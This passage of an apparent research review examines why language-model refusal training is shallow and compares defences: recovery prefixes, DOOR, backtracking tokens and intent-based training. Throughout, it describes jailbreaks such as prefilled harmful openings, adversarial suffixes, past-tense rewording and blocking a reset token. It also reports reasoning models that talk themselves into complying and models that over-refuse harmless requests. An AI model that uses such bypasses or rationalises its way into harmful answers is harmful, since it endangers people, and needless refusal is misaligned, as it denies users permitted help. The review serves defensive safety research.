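| Collected jailbreak prompts | 41.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Repeated rewording by another model | 76.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
| Request hidden in a coding task | 86.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% |

The training data contained none of these attacks. Recovery prefixes alone, essentially the method of Qi and colleagues, helped a great deal when the attack turned the request into text to continue, but the prefixes did nothing against rewording or the coding task. The "sorry" targets helped against all six attacks.

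Yuan, Jiao and colleagues tested whether any training on harmful answers would have done as well. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Their DPO training used the same safe and harmful answers but no refusal targets inside the harmful ones, and the coding attack still succeeded 87.5% of the time. This favours the view that the benefit comes from the states labelled with refusals.

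The "sorry" term also makes the model refuse much more often in general. On XSTest, a collection that includes harmless questions such as the one about killing a Python process, over-refusal rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data reduced over-refusal on the remaining examples to 18.0%, but the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The 18.0% probably understates over-refusal on other harmless questions, since the added examples came from the same collection as the test. Still, 13.2% is far below the 70.6% average attack success rate of the model with plain refusals, so a general tendency to refuse can explain only part of the gain.

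A late refusal is of little use if the answer has already given the harmful instructions. When Yuan, Jiao and colleagues counted every answer with any harmful step or information as a successful attack, the average success rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%. Their model mostly switched to refusing before it had disclosed anything harmful.

### Recovery examples with a penalty on harmful answers

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, combine recovery examples with a term that makes harmful answers less likely. Their method, DOOR (Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal), has the loss

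$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and $\beta$ sets how sharply the penalty responds. As the harmful answer becomes much less likely than under the reference model, the gradient of the penalty fades to zero. Without that brake, pushing a probability down indefinitely tends to damage the model's other abilities. A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the tokens that turn an answer around, such as "cannot".

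Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on recovery examples alone, which they describe as equivalent to the method of Qi and colleagues. The results for Llama-3-8B separate the contributions:

| Test | Original | Recovery examples | DOOR | W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced openings, attack success | 54.7% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Adversarial suffix | 30.7% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| AutoDAN | 19.8% | 13.6% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
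| Attack over several turns | 52.1% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 44.7% |
| XSTest, share refused | 40.9% | 39.6% | 40.7% | 44.0% |

Recovery examples account for most of the improvement against forced openings. Gains were smaller against the suffix and AutoDAN attacks, which were held out and used requests from a separate benchmark. Attacks that lead up to the harmful request over several turns worked almost as well as before. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the refusal data contained no long conversations, a kind of coverage failure the method is vulnerable to.

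Over-refusal barely changed, except with W-DOOR. Zhao and colleagues think cutting an answer at a random point sometimes leaves a harmless prefix, and the model then wrongly learns to refuse after it. That would be a flaw in how they chose the prefixes, and a developer could fix it by checking where each answer turns harmful.

### Discarding the unsafe part

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) cut each unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier flagged the part that remained. They trained the model to follow this prefix with a special reset token and a new, safe answer. When the model is in use, the software removes everything up to the reset token from the output, so the user sees only the new answer, but the model still has the removed text in its context while it writes.

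SFT on these examples had little effect. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to ordinary harmful requests 5.3% of the time after normal SFT and 4.8% after SFT with resets, and the second model used the reset token in only 0.2% of answers. Zhang, Chi and colleagues then added DPO. In some pairs, the preferred answer recovered from an unsafe prefix, and in others it continued from a safe prefix without a needless reset. After DPO, the model reset in 49.9% of answers and gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a model trained with DPO but without resets.

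This fits poorly with the claim that only the states matter, since the SFT data already contained unsafe prefixes with the right continuation. It doesn't support RL either, because DPO here used fixed pairs, with no sampling from the model. The reason may be that the reset token was new, so its probability started near zero, while the words of a refusal are already fairly likely in many states. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite ranking for ordinary refusals. In their tests with Llama-3-8B, forced openings succeeded 21.0% of the time after DPO and 7.1% after SFT on recovery examples. The training objective evidently matters, but neither SFT nor DPO is better in every case.

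With DPO, backtracking also lowered the success rates of attacks that the training had not included. For Llama-3-8B, the rate fell from 85.0% to 2.6% for prefilling, from 62.5% to 16.5% for the adversarial suffix, and from 84.0% to 37.0% for AutoDAN. It fell from 73.0% to 21.0% for another attack, designed both to suppress the reset token and to obtain a harmful answer. The models almost never reset on prompts unrelated to safety, and their general helpfulness scores did not fall, but neither measure covers over-refusal. On the safety prompts, backtracking delayed the first useful token by about a second on average.

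All of this assumes that the attacker cannot block the reset token, but anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system of this type, in which models were trained to delete only the last few tokens of an answer. When the researchers blocked the deletion command, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 1% to 18%.

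One comparison in the same paper bears directly on coverage. Sel and colleagues inserted harmful passages into safe answers and used SFT to train five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models to delete the passages with a command. They then trained these models further with RL, and compared them with another set that had RL without the deletion command.

| Training | Harmful text inserted mid-answer | Ordinary harmful requests |
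|---|---|---|
| None beyond instruction tuning | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| RL without deletion | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| SFT on inserted passages | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| SFT on inserted passages, then RL | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Where the attack resembled the supervised data, all of the improvement came from SFT. RL without such data hardly helped, as expected if the model's own rollouts rarely contained the states that the attack creates. RL made a large difference on ordinary requests, where the model writes the beginning of its own response. Part of that difference may be due to more training, since the RL stage took 550 of the 800 hours of processor time. Sel and colleagues also tested suffix and decoding attacks, but it is hard to say how much was gained there, because their baseline figures are identical to those of Qi and colleagues for Llama-2, which is not one of the models Sel and colleagues trained.

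### Borrowed prefixes and the model's own mistakes

The gap on ordinary requests points to the main worry about recovery examples, which is that a prefix taken from another model's harmful answer may look quite unlike the trained model's own mistakes. Qi and colleagues themselves call their examples synthetic and incoherent, and nobody would expect a model to jump from the middle of an instruction to "I cannot".

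For prefilling, a defender can reply that the mismatch is harmless because the model didn't write the attacker's prefix either. There is also some direct evidence that recovery training transfers to the model's own drift. In tests with no inserted prefix, Zhang, Chi and colleagues switched from always picking the most probable token to random sampling. The share of unsafe answers rose from 5.2% to 14.4% for the baseline Llama, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% for the backtracking one. With ten samples per prompt, the baseline produced at least one unsafe answer on 66% of prompts and the backtracking model on 16%. The decoding results of Qi and colleagues are consistent with this.

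Developers can also make the prefixes more like the model's own writing. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests and took the harmful answers from that copy. The copy's mistakes still differ from the original's, but they share its vocabulary and style.

The least favourable result for this case comes from outside refusal. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to wrong answers, then tried to remove the habit. Plain SFT on correct reasoning reduced the cheating rate from 70.3% to 5.9%. SFT on cut-off cheating answers, each followed by a correction and sound reasoning, reduced it to 8.4%, so the recovery examples gave no benefit over plain SFT. RL that started partway through cheating answers reduced it to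 2.0%. After 2,000 new examples of cheating, both supervised versions were back at about 35%. The test is harder than refusal in one respect, because the right continuation differs for every question and a model cannot rely on one stock phrase.

### States that nobody foresaw

A dataset covers only the failures that its makers thought of. Qi and colleagues trained on harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, and Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that a model with similar "deep alignment" training had only shallow protection when they forced openings of up to 2,500 tokens. Developers can easily fix this by cutting off the harmful answers later, or by putting a refusal target at every position, as DeRTa does. But conversations over many turns and requests hidden in code need new kinds of data, which developers add in response to attacks that are already known.

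Some defences try to avoid the list. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, disturb the model's internal state instead of its text. They feed activations from the model's pre-fine-tuning version into a middle layer and train the model to behave well regardless. This raised refusal of held-out jailbreaks from 54.8% to 95.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without anyone having to imagine those jailbreaks.

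A defence against attacks through the prompt can also work against forced openings. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one such defence cut the average success rate of prefilling attacks from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models. The rate was 5.5% or lower on three of them, so it must have averaged at least 46% on the other two. For models like those two, the paper concedes that training on prefixes may still be necessary.

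The remaining weak results are against rewording and hidden requests, where recovery prefixes alone achieved nothing. A defender can fairly attribute these to a failure to recognise harm rather than a failure to recover. If a disguise keeps the model from recognising a request as harmful, the model has no reason to turn back, and practice at turning back will not help, whether it comes from SFT or RL. The success of the "sorry" targets against both attacks complicates this reply, because it suggests that the harm often becomes recognisable once the model has written part of the answer.

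## The case that weak refusal has other causes

If exposure bias is the explanation, a model recovers badly from a compliant opening because its training never included one. There are two rival explanations. One is that the model learns little from the later tokens of an answer, even when the training data includes them. The other is that many jailbreaks work because the model never treats the request as harmful, so it complies from the first word and there is no drift to correct.

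### Late tokens that teach little

When Qi and colleagues started a base model's answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", it nearly always went on to refuse, without any safety training. Supervised training on the rest of such a refusal has little left to correct. Lyu and colleagues build a theory of shallow alignment on this observation. They call the underlying property autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to extend whatever the text has begun. A base model has this property on a dataset if, for every text $y$ in it and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ such that

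$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c.$$

They assume this holds for harmful prompts followed by either a refusal or a harmful answer. Any finite answer meets the definition if $t_c$ falls after the answer ends, so the assumption matters only when $t_c$ is small.

The link to learning runs through the logits, the scores that the model computes for every token and then converts into a vector of probabilities $p$. The matrix $A = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ describes how the probabilities respond to small changes in the logits. If the next token of the text has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, then

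$$\|A\|_F^2 \le 1 - \sum_v p_v^2 < 2\epsilon,$$

where $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A confident prediction is therefore hard to move. Suppose also that the gradient of the logits with respect to the model's parameters never exceeds a constant $C$. The contribution of a late token to the SFT gradient then satisfies

$$\left\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t})\right\| < \frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

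For a token with 99% probability, the bound is about $0.14\,C$, roughly a tenth of the $\sqrt{2}\,C$ maximum for any token.

Lyu and colleagues derive a similar bound for DPO. Their main theorem covers training over many steps and shows that predictions for late tokens stay close to the base model's. It assumes that the parameters move only a limited distance in total and that the model learns the early tokens. Real training runs may exceed that limit, and the theorem does not cover RL.

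The measured probabilities are well below what the assumption requires. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and computed the probability that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models assigned to each token. For both kinds of answer, it rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound is $2C$, which rules nothing out because it exceeds the largest possible contribution. Calculated directly, the gradient with respect to the logits has a norm of 0.5 to 0.7 for a token with a probability of 50%, and 1.0 to 1.4 for a token with a probability of 1%, so late tokens would still carry about half the signal of very surprising ones.

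Lyu and colleagues accept that their data support only a "soft" version of the assumption. They point out that many wordings can express the same continuation, so 0.5 is high for one exact token. This defence is partly convincing, because much of the remaining gradient probably affects how the model words a refusal, and only a little affects whether it refuses.

### Harm after a long refusal

If a model continues whatever text came last, an attack can work without changing the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues let an answer begin with a genuine refusal, sometimes a long one, and then inserted a short harmful passage at a random position. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, continued the harmful passage more than 75% of the time, and inserting ten tokens was often enough.

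They then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further supervised training. The ranges below are attack success rates for harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens:

| Further training | Harmful passage inside a refusal | Forced harmful opening |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 77–86% | 75–84% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 18–34% | 4–21% |
| Refusals after harmful passages inside refusals | 3–6% | 7–21% |

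The last row comes from trying 32 positions for each harmful passage and training on the one where the current model most strongly preferred continuing the passage over refusing. The success rate of an adversarial suffix also fell, from 34.5% to 2.5%.

These rates come from a crude test that counted an attack as a success if none of a fixed list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens. It therefore counted garbled text and unusually worded refusals as harmful. The test also favours models recently trained to give standard refusals. Even so, scoring errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the first row and the others.

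Accounts based on openings alone have trouble explaining this result. The first tokens were exactly those that safety training teaches, yet they gave almost no protection against what came later. Exposure bias in its general form could still explain the result, because a refusal interrupted by harmful text is also a state that no written refusal contains. But the proposed remedy, RL on the model's own rollouts, would not reach that state, because a model that has just refused will hardly ever write such a passage itself. This agrees with the experiment by Sel and colleagues, where RL without supervised deletion examples hardly helped against harmful text inserted mid-answer.

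Lyu and colleagues conclude that training on harmful openings transfers poorly to passages later in the answer, but their own figures show better transfer than that. Such training removed between three fifths and three quarters of the successful insertions, even though it included no examples of a harmful passage after a refusal.

### Incomplete learning

Bach and colleagues argue that SFT, RL from human ratings and DPO all leave later tokens undertrained, a problem they call incomplete learning. One reason they give is that a later token depends on a longer context, which dilutes its gradient. The other is that an early token influences every later prediction, so the parameters behind it receive gradient from many terms of the loss. Neither reason is decisive for current models. In the standard transformer architecture, the signal from a token passes through the same number of layers whatever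 its position, and every position uses the same parameters.

Their evidence begins with a count of "base-favoured" tokens, which a base model gives a higher probability than an aligned model does. For harmful prompts with a forced opening, they counted about 45 such tokens at the first few positions and 35 after the fifteenth, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless prompts. These counts are hard to read as a sign of missing training, because if training had left a position untouched, the two models would agree there and no token would be base-favoured. The comparison also paired the Llama-3.1 base model with the previous version's chat model, so some differences may be unrelated to safety.

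Bach and colleagues found stronger evidence by intervening while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing. They lowered the logit of each token the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the two models. With four harmful tokens supplied, this cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general tests changed by at most a point or two. Exaggerating the changes that training had already made therefore stopped almost all the harmful answers, which suggests that training had moved late predictions in the right direction but not far enough. However, the model's divergence from the base model also rose from below 2 to between 6 and 10, so some of the safe answers may have been garbled.

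They also trained a similar correction into the models. With longer forced openings, the attack success rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model. The training used 330 harmful prompts together with harmful answers, so it supplied the states that written refusals lack, and the result doesn't favour incomplete learning over exposure bias. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues worked almost as well, with an attack success rate of 0.8% compared with 0.5% for the trained correction.

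### Gradient size and on-policy training

If late tokens carry a weak signal under any training method, switching to on-policy training should do little by itself, because a model is at least as confident about the later tokens of refusals it samples itself as about those of refusals from another source. Young's zero-gradient theorem leads to a similar prediction for RL through a different argument.

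The prediction is different for a late token that has low probability under the model. Let $r$ be the chance that the model turns back during a harmful answer, and suppose the answer ends harmfully otherwise. A supervised recovery example raises the log-odds of turning back with a strength of $1-r$. RL with a reward of 1 for a safe ending and 0 for a harmful one raises them with an average strength of $r(1-r)$, because the model must first turn back by chance. For $r = 1\%$, the supervised push is 100 times as strong on each visit to that state. The theory of Lyu and colleagues therefore fits the success of supervised recovery examples well, since a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer has very low probability under the model.

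None of this excludes exposure bias. The argument for it assumes that a model behaves after a compliant prefix much as it did before safety training, but gives no strong reason why. Autoregressive consistency provides one. If the base model confidently continues a harmful answer, those predictions are hard to change, and training on refusals elsewhere will barely affect them. The model would then have had no training in those states because the data was missing, and little would have carried over from other states because the gradients were small.

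### Requests that the model does not treat as harmful

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early analysis of why safety training fails, distinguishes two causes. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow harmless instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker can add an innocent-looking instruction about how the answer should begin. If the model follows it, the attacker gets a compliant opening without writing any of the answer directly. This is compatible with exposure bias, because the harm still depends on what the model does after that opening.

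The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a vast range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of prompts, so it can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. This failure does not require drift within the answer.

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, complied with 1% of the direct requests. With 20 past-tense attempts per request, at least one attempt succeeded for 88% of them. Repetition accounts for part of this increase. If every attempt had an equal and independent chance of success, 20 tries at 1% would succeed at least once for 18% of requests, and reaching 88% would take a chance of about 10% per try. On that assumption, the past tense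 made each attempt about ten times as likely to work.

Rewording harmful requests in the future tense bypassed refusals less often than rewording them in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took this to suggest that models treat questions about history as more harmless than hypothetical ones. They also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo could learn to refuse past-tense requests through supervised fine-tuning when the training prompts included some.

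### Refusal and distance from the training prompts

Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, measured how far such a repair extends. They fine-tuned three models from 2024 to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts, showing each prompt about 34 times. They then sampled ten answers to each of 2,999 other jailbreak prompts and compared the refusal rate with the distance to the nearest training prompt, as measured in the model's internal representations. The last two columns give the levels at the near and far ends of the fitted curve:

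| Model | Average refusal before training | After training, near | After training, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 87% | 26% |

The models refused at most one in 30 ordinary harmless requests, so they had not learned to refuse everything. After training, Llama and Qwen refused the most distant prompts no more often than they had refused prompts on average before training. But the original models may also have refused those distant prompts less often than others, and the fitted curves show refusal after training, not how much it improved. The pattern also depends on how distance is measured. When Wang and colleagues measured it using the representation of the prompt's final token, Llama's refusal rate fell with distance only from 89% to 49%.

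They also model attackers and developers as players in a game where each training example protects against attacks within a distance $\varepsilon$. In the simplest version, $p$ attacks lie at equal distances around a circle of circumference 1, and the developer can copy known attacks and shift the copies in steps of $1/q$. If $p$ and $q$ have no common factor and $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/(pq)$, no copy lands close enough to another attack to help, so the developer has to meet all $p$ attacks, one per round. With $p = 5$ and $q = 3$, the threshold is $1/15$, and if $\varepsilon$ is slightly larger, three rounds are enough instead of five. A real space of prompts is far more complicated, but the game illustrates how a small difference in how widely a training example generalises can have a large effect.

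### Grouping prompts by intent

A developer who trains on disguised harmful requests may teach the model to refuse the disguise. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, tried to prevent this by putting 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests into the same seven kinds of disguise, such as role-play. In each training target, the model first restates the plain request and then gives the answer that it originally gave to that plain request. They tested the parts of this method on Qwen2.5-7B:

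| Training data | Refusal of altered harmful requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Harmful requests only | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| With plain harmless requests | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| With disguised harmless requests | 43.6% | 76.0% |
| With plain harmless requests and restating | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| With disguised harmless requests and restating | 63.6% | 69.7% |

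Disguised harmless examples and restating worked much better together than separately, as one would expect if the original model had trouble identifying the request behind the disguise. But over-refusal was also high, so the model may just have been refusing more requests of every kind, including harmful ones.

A second version of Wu and colleagues' supervised training method largely answers that doubt for Qwen. Its loss penalises the model for leaning towards refusal more under some disguises of a request than under others, and pushes the average leaning up for harmful requests and down for harmless ones. Refusal of altered harmful requests rose to 46.7%, while over-refusal fell to 17.4%, below the original model's rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the same method raised over-refusal from 30.9% to 38.9%, so it did not make every model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.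 Across 15 kinds of attack absent from training, it also cut the average success rate over three models from 47.2% to 12.4%.

Training on more prompts does not always strengthen refusal. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* trained three open models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in many languages. On a separate multilingual test, jailbreaks became more successful against all three, by up to 16.6 percentage points. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with unfinished prompts that invite the model to complete them. Training on three kinds of unfinished prompt made the model more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. The paper suggests that an abrupt refusal conflicts with the model's tendency to continue a text coherently, which would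 make autoregressive consistency part of the problem on the prompt side too.

### Recognition and recovery together

If the model fails to recognise a request as harmful, on-policy training offers no obvious cure. The probability of meeting a state during RL is

$$\mathcal{D}(x)\,\pi_\theta(y_{<t} \mid x),$$

where $\mathcal{D}(x)$ is the share of training prompts that are $x$. Sampling from the model changes only the second factor. If the prompts include no past-tense requests, neither SFT nor RL trains on one. This explanation therefore predicts that RL will have little advantage over SFT on reworded requests when both use the same prompts. It predicts a large improvement when the prompts themselves change, as they do in self-play. Andriushchenko and Flammarion count RL from human ratings among the methods that proved brittle. Shida and colleagues designed their combined attacks on gpt-oss-20b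 as a test of mismatched generalisation, though the test could not isolate the effect of RL.

Poor recognition and poor recovery can occur in the same model. In the earlier formula for harmful answers, a good disguise raises $q$, the chance of a compliant opening, while exposure bias concerns $r$, the chance per token of turning back. If a disguise raises $q$ to 90%, a model that never turns back gives a harmful answer 90% of the time. A model with a 5% chance of turning back at each of 40 tokens gives one 12% of the time.

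That calculation assumes that the disguise leaves $r$ unchanged, which is doubtful. According to *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, refusal in current models depends on a single dominant internal feature, and jailbreak prompts suppress it. Suppressing that feature could make the model less likely to refuse at the start or to turn back later. Recognising the harm may not be enough either, since the reasoning models that Yong and Bach studied often identified a request as harmful and then complied. Practice at recovery could therefore fail on the disguised requests where it would be most useful. In experiments by Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, recovery prefixes alone failed against repeated rewording.

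## Whether the harmful opening comes from the model or from an attacker

In imitation-learning theory, the learner's own errors lead it into unfamiliar states, as when a cloned controller steers a car off the road. In prefilling, an attacker writes the start of the model's response, so the model can end up in a state it might never have reached by itself, without having made a mistake. Training on the model's own rollouts could therefore leave it poorly prepared for an opening that an attacker picks, even if it prepares the model well for its own errors.

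### Average and worst case

Let $f_\theta(x,p)$ be the probability that an answer ends harmfully after prompt $x$ and prefix $p$. On-policy safety training tries to lower an average of this quantity, while security against an attacker depends on its maximum:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[f_\theta(x,p)\big]}_{\text{average over the model's own states}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\max_{(x,p)\,\in\,\mathcal{S}} f_\theta(x,p)}_{\text{maximum over allowed states}}$$

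The average weights each prefix by how often the model writes it. The maximum is taken over $\mathcal{S}$, the set of states that the attacker can bring about, and depends only on the worst of them. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, similarly explains that attacks are easier to devise than defences because an attacker needs only one path that works.

Suppose a model begins 1% of its answers to a harmful request with opening A, and 5% of those answers end harmfully. It begins one in a million answers with opening B, and 90% of those end harmfully. Halving the failure rate after A roughly halves the average failure rate over all answers but leaves the maximum over openings at 90%. Repairing B completely lowers the maximum to 5% but reduces the average by less than 0.2% of its value, so training on the average puts almost no weight on repairing B.

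A low average does give some protection against a chosen prefix, but not much. If the average for a prompt is $\varepsilon$, no single prefix can contribute more than that, so

$$f_\theta(x,p) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\pi_\theta(p \mid x)}.$$

If a model gives each token of a ten-token opening a probability of 10%, the whole opening has a probability of $10^{-10}$. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 10% after that opening, the average failure rate would have to be below $10^{-11}$, which is too low for any test to measure.

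A developer can lower the maximum by training the model to return to refusing from any state in $\mathcal{S}$, or by shrinking $\mathcal{S}$ so that attackers cannot reach the bad states.

### Four routes to a compliant opening

| Failure | Prompt | Compliant opening | Relevant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Chosen by the attacker | Written by the attacker | Worst prompt and worst prefix |
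| Adversarial suffix | Chosen by the attacker | Written by the model under the suffix's influence | Worst prompt, average over the model's prefixes |
| Repeated or high-temperature sampling | Plain harmful request | Written by the model by chance | Average, multiplied by many tries or a changed setting |
| Self-jailbreaking | Plain harmful request | Written by the model while it reasons | Average |

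A prefilled opening can differ from the model's own writing, and the model may react to the difference. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions of taste, such as whether they would choose indie or blockbuster games. They then inserted reasoning for the option the model normally rejected. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, returned to its usual choice 48.6% of the time. When asked whether it had written the text, it disowned about 35% of the insertions and none of its own text. A clash with the model's usual choice mainly affected whether it returned to that choice, while an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether it disowned the text. A prefilling test may therefore overstate how well a model would recover from reasoning it had drifted into by itself.

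With an adversarial suffix, the attacker controls only the prompt. Xu and colleagues include suffix attacks in their survey's threat model but leave out prefilling, because they want to study jailbreaks that come from the model's own behaviour. The compliant openings that a model produces after a suffix are on-policy states, so RL would sample many of them if its training prompts contained such suffixes. Without those prompts, RL would sample them as rarely as it does on plain requests.

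Sampling attacks work by repeating an ordinary prompt, without inserting an opening. In the earlier worked example, the model that never recovers from a harmful opening gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, compared with 0.26% for the model that can recover. Over 100 tries, an attacker has an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from the first model and a 23% chance from the second. Recovery helps, but the attacker can make up for it with about eight times as many tries.

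Raising the temperature makes rare openings more common. At temperature $\tau$, the software replaces each token's probability $p_i$ with $p_i^{1/\tau}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the only possible first tokens were "I" at 99.99% and "Sure" at 0.01%, a temperature of 2 would raise "Sure" to about 1%. This hundredfold increase is far smaller than the factor of $10^{10}$ by which prefilling raises the probability of the ten-token opening above. A model that had learned to recover from its own rare bad states would keep most of that benefit at a higher temperature.

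### Models that reason their way to compliance

The clearest case of a model drifting away from refusal without an attacker's help is what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, which they found in reasoning models given plainly worded harmful requests. The models' reasoning included guesses that the user was a security professional, that the request was hypothetical, that the law might differ in the user's country, or that answering could do some good.

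The nine models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Five had received SFT on reasoning examples, one both SFT and RL, and one had an undocumented training history. Yong and Bach list the remaining two as trained with RL alone, but one of these, from NVIDIA, started from a model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B, received RL on about 47,000 mathematics problems and also self-jailbroke, so on-policy training does not prevent this kind of drift when the training prompts contain no harmful requests.

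These models gave harmful answers at rates of 60% or more, but the threshold was low, because a mostly unhelpful answer counted as harmful if it contained one real detail. Self-jailbreaking also explains only some of these answers. In 40% to 80% of them, a judge model that agreed well with human labels found no rationalising sentence in the reasoning, so the model had complied without first justifying it.

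The training data did not obviously teach the habit. The s1.1 models were trained on only 1,000 examples of reasoning on science and puzzles, and Yong and Bach found that these contained none of the typical phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical". The models could still recognize harmful requests. When asked directly, they classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe.

To look for a mechanism, Yong and Bach studied the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model. They identified two directions in its internal activations, one that tracks compliance and one that tracks how harmful the request appears to the model. They found each direction by comparing responses under opposite instructions, for example always to help and always to decline. They then measured how far single sentences of reasoning moved the model along each direction, in 102 cases that they had labelled by hand:

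| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalising sentence | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement without a rationalisation | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The replacement sentences came from the same model at the same point, with all the earlier reasoning unchanged, so the difference is due to the sentence. This is what compounding error would look like inside a model, because one bad sentence puts the model in a state where another is more likely. When Yong and Bach appended the bad sentences to harmful requests, the original Qwen model, which had refused those requests, often complied, and so did models from other families.

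Yong and Bach also pushed the activations back towards perceived harmfulness just after a rationalising sentence. Without the push, about 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the request. Stronger pushes produced more refusals. The model could still refuse at that point, but its internal signal that the request was harmful was too weak. A failure to recognise harm and a failure to recover are hard to separate here, because the model's own text weakened its recognition.

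Drift is only part of the mechanism. The compliance score of s1.1 was already strongly positive at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, while that of the original Qwen model was strongly negative. Reasoning training had made the model readier to comply from the start. But Yong and Bach cite an earlier finding that reasoning models become much safer when forced to answer without reasoning, which suggests that this initial readiness often leads to a harmful answer only if the model reasons first.

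### The repair with 50 examples

Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 from the Qwen model with 50 safety examples added to the original 1,000. In each, the reasoning recalls a usage policy, explains how the request breaks it and ends in a refusal. They did the same for a reasoning model that they built from Llama-3-8B. Performance on mathematics and science held up in s1.1. These are the attack success rates:

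| Requests | s1.1-7B | With safety examples | Llama reasoning model | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| Adaptive prompt attack | 85.4% | 14.3% | 87.2% | 16.7% |
| Past-tense rewording | 88.6% | 16.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% |
| Prefilling | 92.1% | 14.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

After the repair, about 37% of s1.1's safe answers still contained an attempt at self-jailbreaking in their reasoning. If that share applies to the plain requests, about 35% of all answers to them contained an attempt but ended safely. Even if all of the 4.9% that ended harmfully also contained one, about 88% of the answers with an attempt ended safely.

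This is evidence against the claim that supervised data without bad starts cannot teach recovery. The 50 examples were fixed texts that the model had not written, and the reasoning in the published sample leads towards refusal from its first sentences. Yet the model learned to refuse after its reasoning had begun to go wrong. However, the bad starts it recovered from may be mild. In the example that Yong and Bach print, the model briefly considers discussing a computer virus in a historical context and then drops the idea, which is much easier than abandoning a half-written plan.

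The repair was weaker against attacks, which the safety examples did not include. Under each attack, the repaired models failed about two to four times as often as on plain requests. More data of the same kind barely helped. A model trained on all 1,000 safety examples still failed on 21.4% of WildJailbreak, compared with 24.6% for the repaired Llama model. Yong and Bach conclude that safety reasoning data needs to include adversarial prompts. In terms of the two objectives, training on 50 ordinary examples greatly reduced average-case failure but left much of the worst-case failure.

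### Who can still prefill an answer

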